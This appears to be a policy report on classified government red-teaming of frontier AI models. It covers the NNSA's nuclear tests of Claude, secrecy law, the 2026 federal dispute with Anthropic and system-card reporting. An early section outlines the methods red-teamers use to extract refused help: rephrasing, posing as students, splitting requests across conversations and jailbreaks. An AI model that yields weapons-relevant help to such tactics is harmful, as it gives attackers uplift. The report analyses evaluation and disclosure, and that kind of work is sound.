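# Publishing findings from classified government red-teaming of frontier AI models

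## Why some government tests of AI models are classified, and who sees the results

In classified red-teaming, government staff with security clearances test AI models in secured facilities, and the questions or results are secret by law. They test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude. The testers look for knowledge and skills that could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or break into important computer systems. The best-known US example began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, started testing Claude. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

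Outsiders therefore often learn that a test happened and sometimes hear a one-line conclusion, but they rarely get more. This leaves open whether classified testing adds to the public evidence about a model's safety or replaces it.

### What a red team does

Red-teaming is a structured search for flaws in a system, usually by a dedicated team acting as an adversary would. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, includes misuse risks among the things such a team looks for. To test a language model, the team typically breaks a dangerous project into steps and tries to get the model's help with each one. Testers ask directly, then rephrase, pose as students, spread the request over several conversations, or try a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. An expert then judges whether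 the answers are correct and whether they give the user uplift, meaning help beyond what the user could have managed without the model.

Developers frequently give government testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). (NIST is the Commerce Department's standards institute, and CAISI is its AI-testing unit.) With the safeguards in place, testers can have trouble telling whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or is refusing to share it, and a new jailbreak can undo a refusal. Red-teaming is only one phase of testing, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Agencies can also test models in secret using fixed sets of questions with automatic scoring.

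In most fields a company can do all of this itself. It can hire chemists to judge chemistry answers, for example, and they can look things up. For nuclear weapons, the correct answers are classified, and the people who know them may not discuss them. A company without access can count how often its model refuses, but it cannot reliably tell a workable design from a plausible wrong one. It may not even know which questions to ask, because the government normally treats the details of the critical steps in making nuclear material as secret. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* gives the sensitivity of the information as the company's reason for going to the NNSA, and calls evaluating these risks "challenging for a private company acting alone".

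### Restricted Data and the grading problem

The relevant legal category is Restricted Data, which Congress defined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Most classified information in the United States becomes classified when an official decides that it should be, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that the category applies from the moment the information exists, whoever produces it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the information need not come from government research.

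The doctrine can apply to people who have only read public sources. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes the case of Howard Morland, who wrote an article for *The Progressive* in 1979 explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Government lawyers conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that it was dangerous for Morland to put the concepts together. A judge granted a preliminary injunction against publication. The government dropped the case later that year, after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine. The case is relevant to AI because much of what a language model does is put scattered public facts together.

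In practice the category is narrower than the slogan suggests. The Department of Energy applies the Act through a regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), whose current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. New information within the definition counts as secret until the department's Director of Classification rules on it. The director must consider, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists and whether the public would benefit from its release. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, the director may not do so. Basic science and general descriptions of production processes are presumed to be open. Information that private parties generate outside any government contract becomes Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides so in writing,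 with a notice to the public.

It is therefore unsettled whether a chatbot's dangerous answer to an ordinary user is Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would hold someone liable for it. The doubt matters less in a government test, where transcripts that touch on weapons design are secret by default. Under a regulation in the eCFR, anyone holding material that might contain Restricted Data must protect it at its highest potential level until someone trained in classification has reviewed it, and the Department of Energy must clear it before any public release.

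Grading a model's answer can itself produce classified information. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm the technical accuracy of classified information that is already in circulation. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) explains that confirmation can do more damage than the original leak, because readers then know which of many claims to believe. Chavez (2020), in *DOE Gen-16 Rev 2 "No Comment" Policy*, a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, gives staff an example very close to grading a model. An employee owns a publicly available book about the development of nuclear weapons, some of it classified, and writes notes in the margins on the accuracy of the technical details. The department's policy allows the employee to own the book and lend it to a colleague, but not to write the notes.

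An expert who marks a model's answer "correct" can confirm classified information, as a note in the margin of a published article could. The Department of Energy's policy on such comments predates today's chatbots and covers open literature, but its logic also applies to models, since anyone with the same model can ask the same question and get much the same answer. Marking answers "incorrect" also reveals information, because on a multiple-choice question with four options, three wrong answers identify the right one. Declining to grade only the sensitive answers would show which ones are sensitive. The Department warns staff about this selective use of "no comment" and suggests a uniform reply to every question in a classified subject area.

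The grading problem is much smaller when results are published only as a total score. Suppose 20 questions are public and a model answers 13 correctly. There are 77,520 ways to choose which 13, so an outsider learns little about any one answer from the score alone. If the model scored 20 out of 20, however, anyone could get the correct answers by asking it the same questions. If the questions stay secret, a percentage score reveals almost nothing about nuclear weapons, so the grading problem by itself is a weak reason to withhold it.

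### Secret, controlled or simply unpublished

A result may also be missing from the public record for reasons other than Restricted Data. Cyber and biological tests have no born-secret category of their own. Officials classify them as national security information under an executive order, which gives them more choice about what to withhold. Officials made this kind of decision when they classified the threshold for cyber capabilities in Executive Order 14409 (2026).

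Some unclassified information still cannot be released freely. Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Secretary of Energy to prohibit the unauthorised spread of certain unclassified material. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* lists what this covers: the design of nuclear production facilities, the security measures that protect them, and weapons design information that was once Restricted Data. A laboratory could build a test entirely from such material, run it on an ordinary office network and still be unable to publish the questions.

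Companies also withhold some information out of caution or commercial interest, when no law requires them to. A statement such as "we cannot share further details" could describe any of these cases, and a reader needs to know which one applies before concluding that nothing more could have been released.

### Who runs the tests, and who hears about them

The NNSA, a semi-autonomous agency Congress established in 2000, maintains the US nuclear stockpile and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It draws on national laboratories such as Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. In October 2024, President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* directed the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA, to build the means to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. The order covered both classified and unclassified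 tests, "including using restricted data". In *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE*, the department now describes itself as leading this testing for the whole US government.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its official page now uses the name NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Its job is to lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but according to NIST, its agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments. NIST also reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May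 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, through which agencies pool experts and run joint red-teaming exercises. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, ten national laboratories and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence and code-breaking, among the founding members in November 2024. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. CAISI's closest British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models before and after release and publishes some of its findings.

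Only people with the right clearance and a need to know can see a classified result in full. Other agencies can learn of results through the taskforce. The developer may not get the full details, even though it has to fix any problems. When the NNSA and Anthropic built a tool to detect dangerous nuclear conversations, the agency had to keep certain information classified from Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear Safeguards for AI*. Other companies and outside specialists may learn of some results in confidence. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, sorts biological test results into those to publish, those to share with trusted expert networks and those to keep private.

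### Five levels of disclosure

The Forum's tiers sort information by audience. Sorting evidence by content helps readers judge it, as an invented example shows. A biscuit maker fears that a chatbot can help rivals copy its secret ginger biscuit. Its bakers give the model 40 multiple-choice questions about the recipe, eight on each of five topics, with four options per question. The company keeps the answer key in a safe.

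| Level of disclosure | What the biscuit maker publishes | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | "We tested the model in May." | Whether the developer confirms it, and whether the tested version is the one on sale |
| A verdict | "The model gives rivals no meaningful help." | Whether the biscuit maker's later conduct fits the claim |
| An aggregate score | 12 of 40 correct | Whether the score beats guessing, and how other models compare |
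| Item-by-item results | Right or wrong for each numbered question, with its topic | Whether the total hides a strength in one topic |
| Questions with transcripts | Every question, the key and the model's full answers | Whether the questions, the key and the grading were sound, by running the test again |

Guessing would produce 10 correct answers on average, give or take about 2.7, so a score of 12 seems to support the reassuring verdict. But the item-by-item results might show seven of eight correct on the spice mix and five of 32 on everything else. Guessing gets seven or more right on a given topic about once in 2,600 attempts, and on at least one of the five topics about once in 500. The model would then very probably know the spice mix, the one part of the recipe that a rival needs, even though its total score is close to what guessing would produce.

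The transcripts could again change how the score should be interpreted. They might show that the model declined to answer 12 of the other 32 questions and that the bakers marked each refusal as wrong. The low total would then partly reflect safeguards that a jailbreak could remove. Or they might show that the correct option on the spice questions is always the longest one, which would let a model score well without knowing anything about ginger.

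How much a reader can do with a score also depends on the details reported with it, such as the number of questions, who wrote them, whether the safeguards were on, and how human experts did. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is a checklist of such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports with this standard and argues that fuller reporting would let a wider range of experts spot weaknesses in the methods. A result counts as publicly reviewable evidence only when outsiders have enough detail to examine the conclusion for themselves, so a score alone seldom qualifies and a verdict alone never does.

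### The dispute over publication

The argument for secrecy is that the results would help attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* refers to "information and attention hazards" in publications on AI and nuclear threats. Information hazards are true facts that do harm when they spread, and attention hazards are signals that draw attention to a promising route. A published ranking of models by dangerous skill would show an attacker which one to use, and a transcript of a successful jailbreak would show how to get past its safeguards. Official grades of a chatbot's answers may help attackers most, because someone trying to build a weapon with its help otherwise has no good way of knowing when it is wrong.

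The argument against classification is that outsiders cannot catch mistakes. Answer keys contain errors, graders misread answers, and teams under time pressure may try too few ways of getting a model to help. Competing interests can also bias a verdict. The Department of Energy tests frontier models and also promotes AI for its own weapons work. According to NIST, CAISI's remit includes both testing and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Companies can announce only the tests that went well. None of this shows that any particular result is biased, but a reader who sees only a one-line verdict cannot rule out bias.

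Under the eCFR regulation, officials may not classify information to hide errors or prevent embarrassment, and people with clearances can challenge a classification without fear of reprisal. Members of the public can propose that the department declassify something, but they have to describe the information, which is hard when they have never seen the test's questions.

The two arguments conflict mostly over transcripts and item-by-item results. In the nuclear case, the danger to the public is a strong reason to withhold those, but a weak reason to withhold the number of questions or the state of the safeguards. Verdicts are harder to handle, because a finding that a model gives meaningful help could lead attackers to choose it, while a finding that it doesn't is of little use to them. If an agency publishes only the reassuring verdicts, readers can infer the others from its silence, which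 is the same problem as a selective "no comment". The agency would have to decide in advance what to publish about every model it tests, and perhaps withhold each verdict until the developer has fixed the safeguards.

### Supplementing and displacing

Classified testing supplements public evidence when outsiders keep all the public evidence they would otherwise have had about a model and a risk, and also receive something from the classified test, even if only a verdict. It displaces public evidence when a developer or an agency offers a classified result instead of a test that it used to publish, or that it could publish without revealing a secret. It does neither if none of its findings are released and everyone else keeps publishing as before. The test may then make the model safer, but it leaves the public no better or worse informed.

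Nobody can observe what a company would have published without classified government testing, so any evidence that such testing displaces public findings has to be indirect. A company's safety report might cite a government test where earlier editions gave the company's own scores, or an agency might move a subject from open to classified testing and stop reporting on it. There was never much public evidence to displace on subjects where the answer key is Restricted Data, although companies can still publish tests built on open physics and figures on how often their models refuse. Secrecy could displace more in cybersecurity, where researchers have long published benchmarks.

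When it is important to give the public as much as possible, the nuclear rules in the eCFR direct officials to move the secret parts of a document into a classified addendum and leave the rest open. An agency could apply the same standard to an AI test report by publishing the method, the number of questions, the state of the safeguards and the comparison with human experts, and putting the questions and answer key in the addendum. An agency that withholds the whole report when an addendum would be enough is keeping back evidence it could have made public, even if every secret in the report is real.

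## The nuclear agency's tests of Claude, 2024 to 2026

The public knows about the NNSA's tests of Claude from a few company statements, some remarks by officials and two presidential memoranda. These sources show reasonably well when the tests began and what the government wanted from them, but they contain no findings about any model. There is also much less information about the period after February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. It is unclear whether the tests continued after that order.

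### The pilot

Anthropic has given two starting dates for its partnership with the NNSA. The date is February 2024 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and April 2024 in its other statements. The two sides may have reached an agreement in February and begun testing in April, but that is a guess. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that the partnership had begun "last April". This refers to April 2024, though it could be read as April 2025. The same post describes a full year of red-teaming before the next stage of the work, and Axios had reported on the tests in November 2024.

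The testers started with Claude 3 Sonnet. Their pilot programme was to run through February 2025, which gave them time to test that model's successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as well. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in one before.

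Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, five months before Axios described the pilot, so at least part of the testing was on a model that people were already using. After a worrying result, Anthropic could still have strengthened that model's safeguards or trained the next one differently, but it could no longer have delayed the release.

Accounts of the pilot's purpose also differ. Anthropic says it assessed whether the company's models add to the risk of nuclear proliferation. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a way to find out how to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. A model could be safe for cleared staff, who may already know the secrets, and still be dangerous in the hands of the public. The work may well have covered both questions, but a result on one would be weak evidence about the other.

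The clearest official confirmation of the tests came from Wendin Smith, then the NNSA's associate administrator for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, so the evidence for them does not rest on Anthropic's word alone. Smith told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" and called such testing a national security imperative, but did not indicate how Claude had performed.

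### What the October 2024 memorandum ordered

About six months into the pilot, President Biden made this kind of testing a standing duty. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), signed on 24 October 2024, set the Department of Energy three deadlines, counted in days from that date.

| Deadline | What the Department of Energy had to do |
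|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | Seek to develop the capability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after the NNSA received it |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days), then at least once a year | Send the President an assessment of the tests |

The memorandum required the department to create automated tests, keep them up to date, and build an interface for human red-teamers. The department also needed the technical and legal means to move models into secure facilities quickly, including companies' proprietary models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Testers were to examine each model as it was and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (a further round of training) or other changes that might bring out more ability. Fine-tuning matters because a model that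 seems to lack knowledge in ordinary use may become more helpful after training on the right material, and an attacker with a copy of the model could do that training.

The department's duties were limited despite the deadlines. Developers took part voluntarily, so the department could not test a model if its owner declined to supply it. The 30-day limit began when the NNSA received a model at a suitable classification level, whether or not the developer had already released it. One model was enough to meet the April deadline. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, was told to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, but nuclear risk was outside its remit.

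The department's yearly assessment was to summarise the findings for each model, recommend any corrective action and comment on whether the test methods were adequate. It would go to the President through the national security adviser. Agencies also had to give their test results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could cause significant harm to public safety, the institute would tell the developer.

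This chain did not include the public. NSM-25 directed several agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, to publish unclassified guidance on known weaknesses in AI systems where appropriate, but it contained no such instruction for the nuclear tests. Outside readers probably lose most from not seeing the comment on methods, since it would have helped them judge how far to trust a test's conclusion, and officials could have written much of it without discussing weapons design. A day after the signing, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) announced that the NNSA would lead the government's nuclear testing of frontier models, but did not say that the public would be told the results.

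All three deadlines fell after Trump took office in January 2025. Axios had warned in November 2024 that the testing partnerships might not survive the change of president. The partnership with the NNSA lasted at least until August 2025, when Anthropic wrote that their evaluations were continuing. It is unclear whether the department met its deadlines. The pilot was due to end in the same month that the new testing capability was due to start, so combining them would have made sense, but there is no public confirmation that this happened. Any assessments officials wrote were for the President.

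### What became of the findings

Anthropic disclosed no findings in November 2024, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

There is no public sign that this happened. Anthropic may have shared the findings in confidence, and the national laboratories would have been natural recipients, since they have the clearances and the experts. But an outsider can't tell whether the company kept its promise in private or dropped it.

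In August 2025 Anthropic made a different offer, to share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. By then the NNSA had red-teamed Claude models for a year and used what it learned to draw up a list of warning signs in nuclear conversations, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which automatically sorts conversations into concerning and benign. The approach it offered to share was a way of building this classifier. That could be very useful to other developers, but it would not reveal the extent of Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say that it fulfils the earlier plan.

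The August post also gave less detail about the tests than Axios had nine months earlier. Axios named two models, while the post referred only to "Claude models". The post's figures described how well the classifier sorted conversations, not how Claude performed under questioning.

Anthropic later announced its part in the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's effort to use AI in research. The announcement lists the classifier among the "past projects" of a multiyear partnership. "Past" more likely means that the two sides had finished building the tool than that the nuclear tests had ended. They could have kept testing new models after finishing it.

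These statements disclose only that a test took place, which is the first level on the five-level scale described earlier. The problem of selective verdicts might explain why none of them gives even a one-line verdict, but nuclear secrecy alone does not.

### Tests of other companies' models

NSM-25 covered every developer, so Claude was presumably not the only model in the programme. But no comparable public account describes the NNSA testing another company's model.

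OpenAI, by contrast, ran its own nuclear tests of o1 without classified information or Restricted Data. It wrote in the model's system card that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Department of Energy. Companies rarely admit so directly that their own tests leave a gap. The statement also suggests that the NNSA had not yet tested o1 as it was testing Claude, or at least that OpenAI had no such results to draw on.

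OpenAI formed other ties with the nuclear laboratories. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* reported a plan to install OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, partly for work on securing nuclear materials. Weapons scientists who use a model every day will probably learn a good deal about what information it can provide. But they are using it as a tool, and the plan did not commit the laboratory to assessing the models' risks or publishing an assessment.

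The lack of similar accounts about other companies' models is weak evidence that the NNSA has tested only Claude. Anthropic chose to announce its partnership. Another company could have supplied its models on the same terms without announcing it, and the government would have had no duty to disclose it.

### The order to stop using Claude

The 2026 dispute began over how the military could use Claude. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026), the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) approached Anthropic in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to an internal platform. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. The department asked for terms permitting all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

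On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems and label the company a "supply chain risk". He listed what Anthropic had done for the government, including being the first frontier developer to deploy its models at the national laboratories, but did not mention the NNSA's tests.

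Nuclear weapons did come up in the quarrel. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the talks reached a climax over a hypothetical nuclear attack, and whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile. The NNSA's tests had addressed a separate question, which was what Claude might teach someone about building a bomb.

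The next day, Trump directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Salem reported that agencies had six months to phase it out, but PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* described the six months as an exception for the Pentagon and said most other agencies had to stop at once. The NNSA, which is part of the Department of Energy, therefore had six months to wind down its work by Salem's account and no time by PBS's.

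Hegseth also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon, a military contractor whose cloud business had helped Anthropic prepare Claude for the tests. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that the Secretary had no legal power to impose so broad a ban, and that a designation could apply only to the use of Claude in the department's own work.

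Parts of the Department of Energy were using Claude when the order to stop came. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed the Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories among the users. Livermore is one of the NNSA's weapons laboratories. It is not obvious whether an order to stop using a product also bars an agency from testing it for dangers to the public. Red-teamers have to use the model to test it, but the dispute was about relying on it for the agency's work, which they are not doing.

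The NNSA's one known comment did not resolve this. A spokesperson told Salem, in a statement reported on 6 March, that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", but did not mention red-teaming. Other agencies were also uncertain. QOSHE's *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) described officials and contractors trying to act on informal directives, without formal orders, almost three weeks after the announcement.

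The President's order largely did not cover the nuclear classifier produced by the partnership, because the order applied to federal agencies and Anthropic runs the classifier on its own systems. Anthropic could keep using it, but without the NNSA the company might find it harder to learn of new warning signs or to have experts check changes.

### What the courts changed

Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The injunction suspended the Pentagon's designation. It also froze the presidential order covering all federal agencies, according to AFP's *US judge suspends govt sanctions on AI company Anthropic* (2026), and this freeze was the part that mattered for the NNSA.

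Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported. The government filed its notice of appeal on 2 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). So for about five weeks, the Department of Energy was under a presidential instruction that no court had yet blocked. If the tests stopped at all, they most likely stopped during those weeks.

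In the final ruling, in late August, Lin called the Pentagon's move "illegal and baseless". SiliconANGLE reported that officials had conceded during the case that Anthropic had no back door into Claude once the government had installed it, and that the model was no riskier to national security than any other AI system whose inner workings are opaque.

A second case, over a separate designation under a different law, went the other way. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority held that the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's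 Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The September decision lets the Pentagon bar Claude from Defense Department work. The bar does not extend to the Department of Energy, although it could affect the national laboratories' work for the military. None of the rulings requires the NNSA to test anything. At most, Anthropic could win the removal of an obstacle to the tests, leaving the agency free to resume, continue or drop them.

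### The end of the 2024 memorandum

In June, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds NSM-25, which had made nuclear testing a standing duty, and the associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that NSM-25 burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single vendors, but it does not mention the nuclear tests.

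The public text of the new memorandum doesn't mention them either. It gives the Secretary of Energy several tasks, including applying AI to national security missions and helping willing companies protect their technology, possibly through joint red-team exercises. It also orders standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security, but assigns that work to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The duty to send the President a yearly assessment of nuclear risk has ended. If the Department of Energy sent its first assessment on the last day allowed, the second would have been due in July 2026, a month after the duty ended, so NSM-25 may have required only one.

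The testing may still have continued. A classified annex to the new memorandum was due within 90 days and could contain a replacement duty. The Department of Energy's website still describes the department as leading the government's nuclear testing of AI, and an agency can test without a presidential order, as the NNSA did for the first six months of the pilot.

NSPM-11 could also allow testing to continue with a company that the government no longer wants as a supplier. It tells agencies to end contracts for national security systems with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. It does not name Anthropic. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". The NNSA could therefore have lost Claude as a working tool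 but continued to test it. Agencies must report any exceptions to two White House advisers, so outsiders would not necessarily hear of one.

On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for secret information and Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services, which it described as part of its digital modernisation. The environment would suit classified red-teaming, but the announcement gives no evidence that anyone is testing Claude or any other frontier model there.

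### How far the evidence goes

Outsiders can be confident that the NNSA tested Claude, because Anthropic and a named official both confirmed it while the work was under way, in enough detail that either could have exposed a false claim by the other. They also have good reason to accept that the tests led to a safeguard, since Anthropic described how the NNSA's warning signs became a working classifier.

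The classifier does not show how Claude performed in the tests. The testers may have found that Claude gave alarming help, and the two sides built the classifier in response. Or they may have found Claude nearly useless to a weapons builder and wanted a classifier in place before a more capable model arrived. Both explanations fit the public record of a year of red-teaming, a list of warning signs and no published findings. The length of the testing does not show which is right, because nobody has said how many people took part, how many questions they asked or whether Claude's safeguards were on.

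The same problem affects the period since February 2026. Continued testing under an exception would look much like a programme that stopped in March and never restarted. A short, dated list of the models the NNSA has tested would show which had happened. Anthropic released this information for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, apparently without objection from the agency.

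## What companies' safety reports say about nuclear risk

The NNSA has published no findings about Claude, so any public findings are most likely to be in Anthropic's system cards. From May 2025 to February 2026, the cards for its leading models included a short passage on nuclear risk, without results. The cards since April 2026 have had no nuclear section. Over the same period, Anthropic published a great deal about biological weapons and started to publish test results on chemical ones.

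### Five sentences on nuclear risk

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is more than 120 pages long, but only five sentences cover radiological and nuclear risk. Anthropic writes that it runs no tests itself in this area and partners with the NNSA to evaluate its models. It does not publish the results but uses them to develop safeguards. The NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company to protect sensitive information. Anthropic ends the passage by praising the partnership as an example of what industry and government can do together.

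The word "metrics" in the passage suggests that the NNSA scored Claude and gave Anthropic some of the scores. Anthropic explains why the agency shares so little with it, but not why Anthropic publishes none of what it receives. The agency presumably removed the most sensitive material before sharing anything, though it may also have asked Anthropic to keep the rest confidential. If one of the metrics is a total score on secret questions, Anthropic could probably publish it safely.

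The passage refers only to "our AI models", so a reader cannot tell whether the NNSA had tested Opus 4 by the time Anthropic released it. The latest results could have been about an older model.

This gap matters because Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4 covered nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, requires stronger safeguards once a model passes certain capability thresholds. At the time, a model needed the safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It needed ASL-4 safeguards if it could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 had passed the ASL-4 threshold but could not rule out that it had passed the ASL-3 threshold, so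 it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

All three tests that the card lists for the higher threshold are about biology, though a state with moderate resources might well want help with a nuclear programme. Anthropic says it relies on partners to assess nuclear risk, so the NNSA's metrics may have supported its conclusion. Even so, the card gives readers detailed evidence about only one of the four kinds of weapon that the conclusion covers.

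### What a reader can dispute in the biology section

The biology section of the same card takes up about 13 pages. One trial measured how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

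On average, the internet-only group scored 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. Anthropic reports the uplift as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

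| What a reader might ask | Nuclear passage | Biology planning trial |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did they test? | "Our AI models" | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Were the safeguards on? | Not stated | Removed |
| What was the task? | Not stated | Write an acquisition plan in up to two days |
| What was the comparison? | Not stated | A group with internet access only |
| Who judged the answers? | The NNSA, by an unstated method | Deloitte, using a rubric |
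| What result would have caused concern? | Not stated | Uplift above 2.8 times, and especially above five |
| What was the result? | Not published | 2.53 times for Opus 4 |
| What were the test's limits? | Not stated | Written plans are a weak stand-in for real attempts |

These details show that no group could have reached the five-times threshold. The reported uplift is one average score divided by the other, and the internet-only group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only four times. Anthropic gives an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because it would have required a score of 105%. The lower threshold was attainable because it corresponded to a score of 70%, and the group with Opus 4 fell seven points short.

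The 2.53 figure is also uncertain. Anthropic gives both the 25% and the 63% a margin of 13 points but does not say what the margin measures. If it is the standard deviation among about nine participants, the uplift has a standard error of about 0.5, for a range of roughly 2.1 to 3.0. If it is the standard error of each average, the uncertainty is nearly three times as large. In either case, the trial was too small to show that the true uplift was below 2.8, which supports Anthropic's decision to apply the stronger safeguards anyway.

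Anthropic also writes that a text-based trial is a much weaker guide to the real world, where attackers need materials, persistence and hands-on skill. Every participant's plan had critical failures. Deloitte also supplied expert red-teamers and wrote 33 questions about bioweapons for another test in the card, so several of the results depend on one firm's judgement. In that test, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of the 33 questions, short of the threshold of 27, but Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

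The nuclear passage contains no comparable detail, so critics can argue that Anthropic should have published more, but not that the test was too easy, the sample too small or the threshold in the wrong place.

### Following one test from card to card

Published results are also useful because readers can compare them over time. For a later trial, Anthropic asked experts with PhD-level training to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol unworkable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published that November, says the company would consider an average of fewer than 4.5 failures, or an uplift of more than two times, an important sign of growing capability. Participants using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 failures, and the uplift was 1.97 times, just below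 the threshold.

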